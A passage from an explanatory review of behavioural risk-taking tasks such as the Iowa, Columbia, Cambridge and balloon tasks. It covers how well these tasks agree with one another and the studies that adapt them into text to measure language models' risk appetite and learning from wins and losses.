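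The task also relies on players being unable to calculate each deck's net result. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to keep track of the penalties aloud, and even these players could not give the net figures. A language model agent with every past card in its input could add up the results.

### The Columbia task

In the Columbia Card Task, which Bernd Figner and colleagues published in 2009, the player knows the odds. Each round starts with 32 cards face down. The player knows how many are loss cards and how many points each gain card adds and each loss card subtracts, but not where the loss cards are. The round ends when the player stops or turns over a loss card. UBC Sauder's *Columbia Card Task (CCT)* lists the standard settings as one to three loss cards, gains of 10, 20 or 30 points, and losses of 250, 500 or 750 points. In Columbia University's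 *Columbia Card Task*, each of the 24 rounds starts from zero, and the researchers pay one cent a point for three rounds chosen at random.

A loss card subtracts a penalty but leaves the player the points from earlier cards, so the best stopping point is easy to work out. With L loss cards, a gain of g and a penalty of x, the next card is worth turning after n safe ones if g × (32 − L − n) is greater than L × x. With one loss card, a gain of 30 and a penalty of 250, a player who maximises expected value turns 23 cards. With three loss cards and the same payoffs, that player turns four. In 18 of the 27 possible combinations of settings, turning even the first card loses points on average.

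The average number of cards turned doesn't show how a player adjusts to each round. One player might turn ten cards every time, while another turns 23 in a favourable round and none in a bad one. Researchers therefore also look at how much players change their behaviour when the number of loss cards, the gain or the penalty changes.

In the "hot" version, the player turns one card at a time and sees each result immediately. In the "cold" version, the player decides once per round how many cards to turn. Figner and colleagues intended the hot version to provoke strong feelings and the cold version to draw on deliberation. In their steering experiments, Kocielnik and colleagues asked models to name a number of cards in advance, which resembled the cold version.

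In *Confounding dynamic risk taking propensity with a momentum prognostic strategy*, the 129 people who played the hot version turned 27 cards on average, while the 127 who played the cold version turned 13. This gap should not be attributed entirely to emotion, because the order of the cards may also contribute. With one loss card in a fair shuffle, even a player who never stops turns only 16.5 cards on average, so an average of 27 over all rounds is possible only if the loss cards come late. Researchers often rig the hot version in this way so that an early loss doesn't hide how far a player would have gone. Players then see long runs of gains, which could reasonably make them bolder.

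The same study found that the number of cards also depended on how people predict what comes next in a sequence, and that this effect differed between the two versions. The effect was small, at about 3% of the variation, but it means the hot score partly reflects beliefs about streaks.

*Effects of cannabidiol on risky decision-making and autonomic function* used a compromise, a "warm" version in which participants picked cards one by one but learned the results only after they had picked all the cards they wanted. An early loss card cannot end the round, so the researchers do not need to rig the deck. However, players also cannot react to gains or losses within the round, and that reaction is much of what makes the hot version resemble an agent's work.

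### The Cambridge task

The Cambridge task separates judging the odds from deciding how much to stake on them. It grew out of research on drug use. Rogers and colleagues (1999), in *Dissociable deficits in the decision-making cognition of chronic amphetamine abusers*, found that long-term amphetamine abusers had decision-making difficulties similar to those of patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes.

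As in the ten-box betting test described earlier, the player guesses whether a red or a blue box hides a token, then bets part of their current points on the guess. In *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population*, stakes of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% appeared one after another, and the player pressed the screen to accept one. The stakes rose in some trials and fell in others, which also lets researchers measure impatience.

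Choosing the more common colour is always the better guess. The share of trials in which a player does so is called the quality of decision-making, and risk-taking is the average share of points that the player bets. A third score, risk adjustment, shows whether the player bets more when the odds are better. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance* gives the formula, in which each b is the average bet at that ratio of boxes:

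(2 × b at 9:1 + b at 8:2 − b at 7:3 − 2 × b at 6:4) / average bet

The best stake depends on what the player wants to maximise. A player who wants to maximise expected points in each round should always stake 95% on the more common colour. This player's risk adjustment is zero, the same as that of a timid player who always stakes 5%. Under Kelly's rule, which maximises long-run growth, the stakes would be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% as the split goes from 6:4 to 9:1, which gives a risk adjustment of 2.8.

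Most people adjust their bets far less than that. CLOSER's *MCS age 14 CANTAB Cambridge Gambling Task (CGT)* reports results for about 10,850 British 14-year-olds. They chose the more common colour 88% of the time and bet 52% of their points on average, and their mean risk adjustment was 0.99. A player who bet 41%, 48%, 56% and 63% as the odds rose from 6:4 to 9:1 would have almost the same average bet and risk adjustment. At 6:4, that player would stake twice as much as under Kelly's rule, and at 9:1 somewhat less.

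### Do the tasks agree with one another?

People who pump balloons further have only a slight tendency to turn more cards, so these tasks do not all seem to measure one underlying risk appetite. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 healthy adults in Basel and Berlin. The measures included questionnaires, reports of risky activities such as smoking and gambling, and eight behavioural tasks, among them the balloon and Columbia tasks but not the Iowa and Cambridge tasks. The table shows the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

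| | Questionnaires | Behavioural tasks | Reported risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported risky activities | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.08 between two tasks barely helps predict one person's behaviour. Someone in the bolder half of players on one task has about a 53% chance of being in the bolder half on the other. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the result looked almost the same as if the ranks had been random.

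They also looked for a general factor, a single trait that could explain why measures agree. They found one that accounted for a good part of the differences in questionnaire answers and reported activities, but little or none of the differences in the tasks. Co-author Ralph Hertwig said in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that it seemed clear that the tasks do not assess risk preference across situations. Pedroni and colleagues analysed the tasks from the same data in a 2017 companion paper and called the disagreement the "risk elicitation puzzle".

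Noise in the tasks is a real problem, but it does not explain most of the disagreement between them. A subsample of 109 people repeated the measures after six months, and the average correlation between the two sittings was 0.46 for the tasks, 0.68 for the questionnaires and 0.85 for the general factor. Dividing the correlation between tasks, 0.08, by 0.46 gives a rough estimate of what it would be without noise, which is still only about 0.17. Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much larger pool of data. Behavioural measures correlated at 0.20 on average, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

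A more likely explanation is that the tasks require different skills and strategies. Being able to guess an unknown range helps in the balloon task, while arithmetic helps with a price list. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive ability and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that cognitive ability had no correlation with risk-taking on average across behavioural tasks, but that the correlation varied widely between tasks. Frey and colleagues add that people may form their preferences on the spot, in response to a task's instructions and layout. They also suggest that the usual payments may be too small for people to take the tasks seriously, although questionnaires, which pay nothing for any particular answer, were more consistent.

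### Healthy people on the Iowa task

Clinicians read a low Iowa score as a sign of impairment, which makes sense only if healthy people reliably learn to choose the good decks. Steingroever and colleagues (2013), in *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, tested this assumption with two literature reviews and eight data sets. They found that healthy people often prefer the decks with infrequent losses, B and D, although B is a bad deck. Healthy people also varied widely in their choices. People who explore first and then settle on the best option should switch decks less as the game goes on, but the healthy participants showed no steady decline in switching.

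Someone who picks equally often from decks B and D has a clear and consistent preference, but gets a net score of zero, just like someone who picks at random. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, also note that the standard criteria classify many healthy people as impaired.

Overman and Pierce (2013), in *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants*, defend the task by attributing its problems to the testing conditions. They argue that the healthy baseline should come from conditions in which people can do their best. They examine changes such as adding real cards to the virtual ones and allowing more trials. This defence is reasonable for clinicians who want to detect impairment, but it also implies that scores depend heavily on the set-up, so results from different versions are hard to compare.

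Repeating the task also makes scores harder to interpret, because a healthy player's second score partly reflects what they remember about the decks. In the original experiment, healthy people improved when they played again, while E.V.R. did not.

### Links with risks outside the laboratory

The best defence of the tasks is that scores on some of them correlate with people's behaviour elsewhere. Lejuez and colleagues found that people who took more risk with balloons reported more addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behaviour. Balloon scores explained some of the differences in this behaviour that demographics and questionnaires about related traits did not. Aklin, Lejuez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of behavioral measures of risk taking propensity with inner city adolescents*, also linked balloon scores to self-reported risk-taking in 51 high-school students. For the Columbia task, the cannabidiol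 study cites Figner's finding that people who turn more cards report more delinquency.

The larger study by Frey and colleagues suggests these links are weaker. Its average correlation between tasks and reported risky activities was 0.03, although this covers all the tasks and the balloon task alone may do better. Sample size probably explains part of the difference. With 51 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a link tend to overestimate it. These studies also use self-reported outcomes, so they show only that balloon scores correlate with what people say about their lives. Bagaïni and colleagues call for more studies that predict objective outcomes, such as hospital visits, investments and arrests.

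However, Frey and colleagues tested healthy adults aged 20 to 36 and did not seek out extreme risk-takers. A task that fails to rank ordinary people can still identify a group with a severe problem. The Iowa task was built to compare patients with healthy people, and Bechara's six patients differed sharply from the healthy group.

Frey and colleagues also consider behavioural tasks still useful for studying how people respond to a particular kind of choice, such as one where they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. On this view, a balloon score describes how someone handles a growing sum that could vanish at the next pump, and there is little reason to expect it to predict how the same person bets when the odds are shown.

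## What happens when language models take these tasks?

Language models from 2024 and early 2025 avoided the bad decks in the Iowa task better than students did, but most hardly adjusted their bets in the Cambridge task when the odds changed. Few comparable results exist for newer models. All these scores depend partly on how researchers turn a game of buttons and cards into text.

### Converting a human task into text

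People doing the balloon task watch a balloon grow on a screen, but a language model needs the rules, the permitted actions and the result of each action as text. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave five models the same instructions as their human participants. For the Iowa task, the instructions included a hint that some options are worse than others and that a player can still win by avoiding the worst ones.

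A researcher can show the model its results by continuing one long chat, in which each result arrives as a new message, or by writing a fresh prompt for every decision that includes a record of the earlier rounds. Li and colleagues used the second method. Before each choice in the Iowa task, the prompt listed what the model had chosen, won and lost in every earlier round, along with its current total. The students saw each result once and had to remember it.

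The record can be partial. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built text versions of 25 psychological tasks, including the balloon, Columbia and Iowa tasks, and ran each model with five kinds of memory: no history, the complete history, the last six records, the six records whose wording best matched the current situation, and summaries of older events followed by recent events in full. The complete history took up about 35,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per decision on average, compared with about 3,000 for the last six records.

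A scaffold can also make the model write down its reasoning or strategy. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three agent designs in a 100-round Iowa task, using small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20b. The first included the history in the prompt, the second added a short written rationale before each action, and the third kept brief strategy notes and updated them as it played. All three designs improved over the first 40 rounds, but the one with strategy notes improved fastest and finished highest.

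Researchers also disguise the tasks, because a model may have read about them during training. Li and colleagues presented the Iowa decks as treasure chests and changed the payoffs. *Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the letters A to D with random three-letter strings and rotated which label went with which deck. Rotation matters because models can favour an option for its name or position. If the best deck were always third, a model that tends to pick the third option would appear to learn quickly.

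Some adaptations omit part of the original test. Li and colleagues showed all five stakes in the Cambridge Gambling Task at once instead of one after another, arguing that the usual test of impulsiveness does not apply to language models. Their version can measure how much a model bets, but not whether it can wait for a later stake.

One run of a task is weak evidence of how a model behaves, because both the model's output and the game's outcomes vary. Ho and colleagues ran each set-up 18 times, Zhang and colleagues 48 times, and Cao and colleagues five times. Repeated runs show how consistent one model is, so they are not equivalent to testing a group of people, which shows how much people differ from each other.

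For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran two simple computer strategies on the Iowa task. One, called ε-greedy, usually picks the deck with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. The other, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to decks it has rarely tried, so it explores them before ruling them out. For the Cambridge task, they used a player that always stakes the maximum on the more common colour.

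### A balloon as an agent sees it

Suppose an agent is on the fifth of 30 balloons. Its input starts with the rules, under which each pump is worth one point. A record of the first four balloons follows, listing each balloon's type, the number of pumps, the points kept and whether it burst. The input ends with the current balloon's state and a request to inflate or stop.

| Decision | State in the agent's input | Action | Result |
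|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balloon 5, type A, 6 points at risk | Inflate | No burst, now 7 points at risk |
| 2 | Balloon 5, type A, 7 points at risk | Inflate | Burst, 7 points lost |
| 3 | Balloon 6, type C, 0 points at risk; the record now shows that balloon 5 burst on pump 8 | Inflate or stop | |

At the second decision, the agent has more to lose than at the first. At the third, it has just taken a loss and has learned something about type A balloons but nothing about type C. If it then stops earlier on every type, it is reacting to the loss in general, whereas if it stops earlier only on type A, it may just have updated its estimate of when those balloons burst.

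If the researcher asks only once how many times the model would pump, as Kocielnik and colleagues did in their steering experiments, the model makes a single choice without seeing any results. Like an answer to a questionnaire, that choice cannot show how the model learns or reacts to a burst. The automatic version of the balloon task is a compromise, provided that the model sees the result of each balloon before it chooses a number for the next.

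Feeding the model a human participant's history creates a similar problem. The prompt looks like a sequential task, but the model's own choices have no consequences, because the next prompt continues from what the human did. To check how much this matters, Cao and colleagues made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash follow ready-made histories in four tasks, generated by a neural network trained to imitate people. In 43% to 53% of decisions, the models would have chosen a different action from the one in the history.

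### CogBench and the balloon task

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, February 2024), the first large comparison on the balloon task, is now mostly of historical interest. It tested 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2, on seven psychology experiments. The balloon task used ten balloons of each of three types. The chance of a burst on the first pump was 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128, depending on the type, and rose with each pump. The original task had more balloons of each type, but the longer record would not have fit in some models' context windows.

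Models tended either to take no risk at all or to risk everything. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models struggled to understand the risks. The set-up probably contributed to these extremes. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, and most answers were a single character (0 to inflate and 1 to stop) with no reasoning first. A model with even a slight preference for one of these characters would give it almost every time.

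The usual risk score averages pumps over unburst balloons, so it can't be calculated for a player who never stops. CogBench therefore counts every attempt to inflate a balloon. If each burst point is equally likely, a player who never stops makes an average of 28.5 attempts per balloon. A player who knows the burst ranges and maximises average earnings aims for 4, 16 and 64 pumps on the three balloon types, and makes about 21 attempts per balloon. The player who never stops gets a risk score only about a third higher, despite earning nothing, while the player who maximises earnings averages 14 points per balloon.

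Someone who never pumps also earns nothing. This probably explains why Llama 2 70B and its chat version performed equally well on the balloon task but took opposite approaches to risk. A benchmark that recorded only earnings would not have shown this difference.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that proprietary models took more risk than open ones, after controlling for other differences such as size. They had expected the reverse, because companies may add hidden instructions that make a model more careful. The comparison included only six proprietary models, and 24 of the 29 open ones were versions of Llama 2. That sample is too narrow to support a general claim about open models, and all 35 models are now old.

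### Models beat students on the Iowa task

In June 2025, Li and colleagues published a study that tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It also included 360 human participants, mostly students in Xi'an, China, with 120 on each of three tasks.

All five models had higher net scores than the students on an 80-round Iowa task. In the last ten rounds, the students took 62% of their cards from the good decks, C and D. GPT-4o took 71%, and each of the other four models took 96% or 97%. These four also came close to the two computer strategies.

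The choice between the two good decks is a better measure of attitude to risk than the net score. Claude took 88% of its last ten cards from deck D, which had rare but larger penalties, while o4-mini took 80% from deck C, which had frequent small ones. The students split their choices almost evenly. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive than people to how often penalties occur. But the models favored different decks, so language models don't all respond to rare losses in the same way. Some runs may also have settled on deck D before its rare penalty had appeared often enough to judge the deck.

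### What the fitted parameters mean

A net score doesn't show how a player arrived at it, so Li and colleagues fitted a cognitive model to each player's sequence of cards. The model is a set of equations that simulates a player's choices in three steps.

First, as in cumulative prospect theory, the player assigns a subjective value of x^α to a gain of x and −λx^α to a loss of x. Li and colleagues call α outcome sensitivity, and λ is again the strength of loss aversion.

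Second, the player updates a running value E for each deck:

E(new) = A × E(old) + the value of the latest result, if it came from this deck

A is the share of the past that the player keeps from one round to the next, although the paper calls it the learning rate.

Third, the player chooses a deck with probability proportional to e^(θE), where E is the deck's running value, θ = 3^c − 1, and c is consistency. If c is zero, all four decks are equally likely. If c is large, the player almost always takes the deck with the highest running value.

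The table gives the average fitted values.

| Player | A (past kept) | α (outcome sensitivity) | λ (loss aversion) | c (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |

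A result from ten rounds ago keeps only 3% of its original weight (0.71^10) with the students' average A, but 80% with DeepSeek-R1's. Li and colleagues write that people weighed recent and past outcomes more evenly than models did, but their equation implies the opposite, since a lower A gives recent results more weight. It is not surprising that the models gave older results more weight than people did, since every past result was in the prompt.

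The largest difference is in α. In the original Iowa payoffs, ten cards from bad deck B give nine gains of $100 and one net loss of $1,150, while ten cards from good deck D give nine gains of $50 and one net loss of $200. For a player with the students' average α and λ, deck B is worth about 29 units of subjective value and deck D about 25, so the bad deck seems slightly better. This player's low α shrinks large amounts so much that the $1,150 loss counts for little. With GPT-4o's values, deck D is worth about twice as much as deck B.

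An α close to 1 means treating $1,000 as nearly ten times as valuable as $100, so the models may have done well mainly because they added up the money correctly rather than because they were cautious. That would help explain how GPT-4o could beat the students even though its λ is below 1, which means it weighs losses less than equal gains.

Loss aversion is harder to interpret because a few students with high values pulled their average λ up to 1.10, while the median was only 0.59. Claude's and Gemini's values were above that median but barely above the average. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were clearly more loss-averse than both the student average and the median.

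The parameters also interact, so c alone doesn't measure how consistently a player behaves. A higher α or A makes the running values larger, and larger values make choices more predictable even if c stays the same. Gemini's c equals the students' average, yet Gemini almost always chose a good deck by the end.

The fitted values describe a pattern of choices, and a different set of equations might describe the same choices equally well. So even if the values show that a model acted as if it remembered more or felt losses more strongly, it may not have computed anything like them internally.

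### Large bets whatever the odds

The Cambridge task in the same study had 64 rounds in eight phases, each of which began with 100 points. The stakes were the usual five, from 5% to 95% of the current points. Unlike the models, the students often failed to pick the more common colour, especially when the split was 6:4.

The students bet cautiously at poor odds and much more at good odds. The models changed their bets far less:

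| Player | Typical stake |
|---|---|
| o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Around 90% at all odds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% |
| GPT-4o | Generally below 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Usually below 30%, but higher at good odds |
| Students | About 25% at poor odds, rising sharply as the odds improved |

Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 earned higher total scores than the students, GPT-4o earned about the same, and Gemini earned less. Li and colleagues call the high bettors near-optimal because they came close to always staking 95%. This strategy has the highest expected score but usually produces a poor result.

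Suppose a phase contains each of the eight splits from 1:9 to 9:1 once. A player who always stakes 95% on the more common colour wins all eight rounds about 9% of the time and finishes with nearly 21,000 points. One loss reduces this to about 540, and two losses to about 14. The average is around 2,060 points, but in 64% of phases the player finishes with 14 points or fewer. A player who follows Kelly's rule averages about 720 points but typically finishes with nearly 380.

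The instructions asked players to maximise their points, and the total score was the sum of all eight phases. A player who took this literally and considered only the expected score would stake 95%, so the large bets may partly reflect the models following the instructions. This can't fully explain them, because GPT-4o and Gemini received the same instructions and bet much less. The differences between the models are therefore better evidence about risk appetite than the gap between the models and the students, whose bonus pay depended on their scores.

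Li and colleagues also fitted a cognitive model to the bets, in which the parameter ρ measures risk aversion. A player with ρ close to zero ignores the possibility of losing and bets the maximum, while a player with a very large ρ follows Kelly's rule. The median ρ was 6.4 for the students, 0.36 for Claude, less than 0.01 for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and more than 500 for GPT-4o and Gemini. This matches the order of the bets.

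The fitted model is less convincing on beliefs. Li and colleagues report that all five models distort probabilities, treating likely events as more likely than they are. But their equation uses the same number for the player's belief about a colour and the chance of picking that colour. At a 6:4 split, a player who knows the exact odds should still pick the more common colour every time. The equation can fit such reliable choices only if the player believes the chance of that colour is much higher than 60%. The average value for GPT-4o implies a belief of 88%. The reported distortion may therefore only reflect how reliably the models pick the more common colour.

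The equations also fail to describe Gemini. Even with unlimited risk aversion, they imply a stake of about 70% at a 6:4 split, because they assume that Gemini greatly overestimates its chance of winning. Gemini typically staked less than 30%.

Changing the wording or settings of the gambling tasks made little difference to GPT-4o's choices. Li and colleagues tried 19 variations on each task, including different temperatures, rescaled points and stories about economics or medicine, with ten runs of each. GPT-4o continued to prefer deck D to deck C and to bet similar amounts at all odds, though it picked the more common colour less reliably in the economics and medicine versions. Li and colleagues did not run these checks on the other four models, so it's unclear whether the size of those models' bets would change with the story.

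The third task was card sorting, which measures adaptation rather than risk. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. Four of the models made more correct matches than the students, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students. When those four models made mistakes, they more often stuck to the old rule, while the students made more random errors. A similar habit could matter in a betting task whose odds change, but neither gambling task here tested that.

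### The study of 1,763 students

Zhang and colleagues used a much larger human sample for the Iowa task. They compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with DeepSeek-V3 and two models from the Chinese company Zhipu, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played 48 times with ordinary prompts and 48 times with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview could play only when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, they repeated fixed patterns of choices regardless of the results, so Zhang and colleagues excluded those runs. A fixed pattern can produce a high or low risk score by accident. For example, a model that always takes the first deck looks reckless or prudent depending on whether that deck is bad or good.

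DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview earned more than the students overall, and about as much as the 48 students with the highest winnings. The comparison with the students overall somewhat overstates the models' performance because it leaves out the runs that failed to adapt. The top 48 are a demanding comparison group because they make up less than 3% of the students, and some must have been lucky as well as skilled.

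As in the study by Li and colleagues, the fitted parameters show that the models were more sensitive than the average student to the size of gains and losses, and chose more consistently. But the two studies differ on memory. Zhang and colleagues found that people, including the top 48, were better than the models at combining past results over time. Li and colleagues found that all five models retained more information about past results than people did.

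The studies may conflict because they used different equations, as well as different models and payoffs. Zhang and colleagues used equations that separate the learned value of a deck from the urge to try a deck the player hasn't visited recently. Suppose a student leaves a good deck to see whether a neglected one has improved. Li and colleagues' equations don't include this urge, so the student may appear to have forgotten how good the first deck was. With Zhang and colleagues' equations, the same choice can count as exploration, and the student's memory looks better. These equations fitted both people and models better than four alternatives, which is a reason to prefer Zhang and colleagues' account but doesn't prove that the models remember less.

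### Few results for newer models

Few researchers have published risk scores on the balloon, Columbia or Iowa tasks for models released since late 2025. The GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet results come from models that are several generations old. Newer models are closer to risk-neutral in small gambles, so they may not bet like their predecessors in these tasks.

In the most recent work on these tasks, from November 2026, Cao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash without extended reasoning. They mainly studied how memory changes an agent's behaviour, and their main results combine many tasks. Across 17 tasks with a clearly best action, access to some history raised the share of best actions by 7.5 percentage points on average. It helped in 149 of 204 comparisons and hurt in 45.

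In one of these tasks, which is close to the Iowa task, the agent makes 110 choices between options whose payoffs it must learn from experience. Agents with the full history chose the best option 10.9 percentage points more often than agents with only the last six records, and they did better in all 15 matched pairs of runs. A developer who shortens an agent's memory to save money could therefore make the agent look more reckless when it only lacks the records of which options lose.

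Cao and colleagues also measured how closely the agents' choices resembled people's. They trained a neural network on human choices in each task, then checked the probability it assigned to each of the agents' actions. Agents with memory scored higher than those without it. For DeepSeek and Qwen, most of the gain came from more predictable choices rather than a closer match to the spread of human choices.

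The balloon task shows why such a score needs careful interpretation. The human test data contain 157,919 decisions by 141 people, who each played 30 balloons, or about 37 decisions per balloon. A player can stop only once per balloon, so at least 97% of the decisions were pumps. An agent that always pumped would make the most common human choice at every step but never bank a point.

Other recent studies use different games. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on an adapted gambling task with 90 choices between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. The model sees each outcome, but it already knows the odds, so the feedback gives it no information that should change its next choice. A change after a loss would therefore be a reaction to the loss itself or to the new balance.

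Sun and colleagues designed new tasks instead of converting old ones. In their drone task, the wind is hidden, and the agent has to infer it from how far the drone drifts off course. A cautious agent spends more of its moves correcting its course, and fewer flying forward, than an aggressive one. New tasks avoid the problem of models having read about the original, but they lack the decades of human results that exist for the balloon and Iowa tasks.

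There is also some evidence that models can adapt their bets to the situation. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in a game with blinds, which are compulsory bets as in poker. As the blinds rose, the models generally took less risk. One model still entered uncertain rounds but became much less willing to raise the stakes once it was in. Bets in the Cambridge task were nearly flat by contrast, but the two games apply different kinds of pressure. Larger blinds make it more expensive to play at all, while a change from 9:1 to 6:4 makes a bet less likely to win.

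## How do agents learn from wins and losses?

In a sequential task, an agent's choices depend on how it learns as well as on how much risk it accepts. Some language models have learned more from wins than from losses, and others have reacted mainly to the latest result. Either pattern can make an agent seem more or less willing to take risks than it is.

### A rule for learning from results

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It keeps a running estimate V of what an option is worth and adjusts the estimate after each result r:

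V ← V + α(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error, which is positive if the result is better than expected and negative if it is worse. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent adds to its estimate. (It has nothing to do with the α in the utility function or in prospect theory.)

Suppose a slot machine pays either $1 or nothing, and the agent currently values a play at 50 cents.

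| Learning rate | Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 + 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 55 cents | 50 + 0.1 × (0 − 50) = 45 cents |
| 0.5 | 50 + 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 75 cents | 50 + 0.5 × (0 − 50) = 25 cents |
| 1 | 100 cents | 0 cents |

The learning rate also determines how quickly old results lose weight. At a rate of 0.5, the latest result makes up 50% of the estimate, the one before it 25%, and the one before that 12.5%. At 0.1, the shares are 10%, 9% and 8.1%. Relying heavily on the latest results is called recency, and an agent with a learning rate of 1 relies only on the last result.

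As in the equations for the Iowa task, a further step turns the estimates into choices. With two options, the agent picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where β is the consistency parameter.

Researchers also use two measures that need no equations. The win-stay rate is the share of wins after which the agent repeats its choice, and the lose-shift rate is the share of losses after which it switches. A low lose-shift rate can occur because the agent barely lowers its estimate of the chosen option's value after a loss, or because it lowers the estimate a lot but still rates the other option lower.

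### How slow learning from losses can look like a taste for risk

Many researchers use two learning rates, α⁺ for results that are better than expected and α⁻ for results that are worse. An agent with unequal rates misjudges risky options however long it plays. One experiment by Niv and colleagues, whose data *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalyses, included a choice between a sure 20 cents and a coin flip for 40 cents or nothing. Both are worth 20 cents on average. An agent's estimate of the coin flip stops drifting when the typical rise after a win equals the typical fall after a loss, which happens at:

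V = 40 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, the agent values the coin flip at 20 cents. With α⁺ at 0.3 and α⁻ at 0.1, it values the flip at 30 cents and prefers it to the sure money. With the rates swapped, it values the flip at 10 cents and prefers the sure money. The agent has no taste for risk or safety in either case. It picks the option it believes pays more, but the unequal rates have made its estimate of the coin flip wrong.

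People's choices fit this pattern. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Niv and colleagues found that people who learned faster from losses than from gains tended to avoid risk, while those who learned faster from gains tended to seek it. However, simulations in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* produced a similar range of risk preferences without unequal learning rates, so unequal rates are not the only possible explanation.

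An agent that learns at the same rate from wins and losses can still look cautious if it sees only the results of the options it picks. Suppose it can choose between a coin flip and a sure payment, and the coin flip loses the first three times. The agent switches to the sure payment and may never see the wins that would correct its low estimate of the coin flip. An overestimate from early wins doesn't last as long, because the agent keeps choosing the coin flip and later losses bring the estimate back down.

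A researcher can separate learning from risk appetite by also running the task with the odds stated in the prompt. If the agent prefers the coin flip only when it has to learn from results, the preference probably comes from how it learns. A preference that remains when the odds are stated is better evidence of risk appetite.

### Following the latest result

Small models from 2024 relied heavily on the latest result. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people on four tasks. In each task, players chose between the same two options for 100 rounds. They knew nothing about the payoffs at first, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid. Some agents had the previous rounds only as earlier chat messages, while others received the full record in every prompt.

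The researchers compared these choices with those of a player that always picks whichever option paid more in the previous round. On average over the four tasks, the models matched this player in 78% to 91% of choices, depending on the model and format, compared with 67% for people.

Two of the tasks show how this habit can distort a measure of risk appetite. In both, the safe option always paid zero.

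| Risky option | Expected value | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 74% to 90% | 71% |
| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | +0.1 | 14% to 49% | 28% |

The models look reckless in the first task and mostly timid in the second, and following the latest result would produce both patterns. The risky option yields more than zero in 90% of rounds in the first task and 10% in the second, so a player that follows the latest result would pick it about that often.

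After the rare loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, but in the round after that they chose it almost as often as before the loss. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after the loss, and then gradually became more wary. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to people looking for patterns in the results, although there were none.

GPT-4o mini behaved differently in the chat format. In the second task, only 56% of its choices matched the latest-result player, but 92% matched a player that switches whenever its last choice didn't pay a positive amount. Both options usually paid zero or less, so that player switches almost every round. This switching led GPT-4o mini to take the risky option about half the time, so that rate isn't evidence of a balanced attitude to risk.

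Both models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, so these results may not apply to newer models that reason. The results also seem to conflict with those from the Iowa task, where the fitted equations implied that models kept older results for longer than students did. This is possibly because players in the Iowa task see only the payoff of the deck they picked, so they cannot tell which deck would have paid most in the last round.

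### Learning more from wins than from losses

An older paper, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), measured how strongly Claude v1.3 learned from better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results. The model made 96 visits to four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing, and saw only the result of the machine it played. Over 50 runs, the fitted learning rate averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones.

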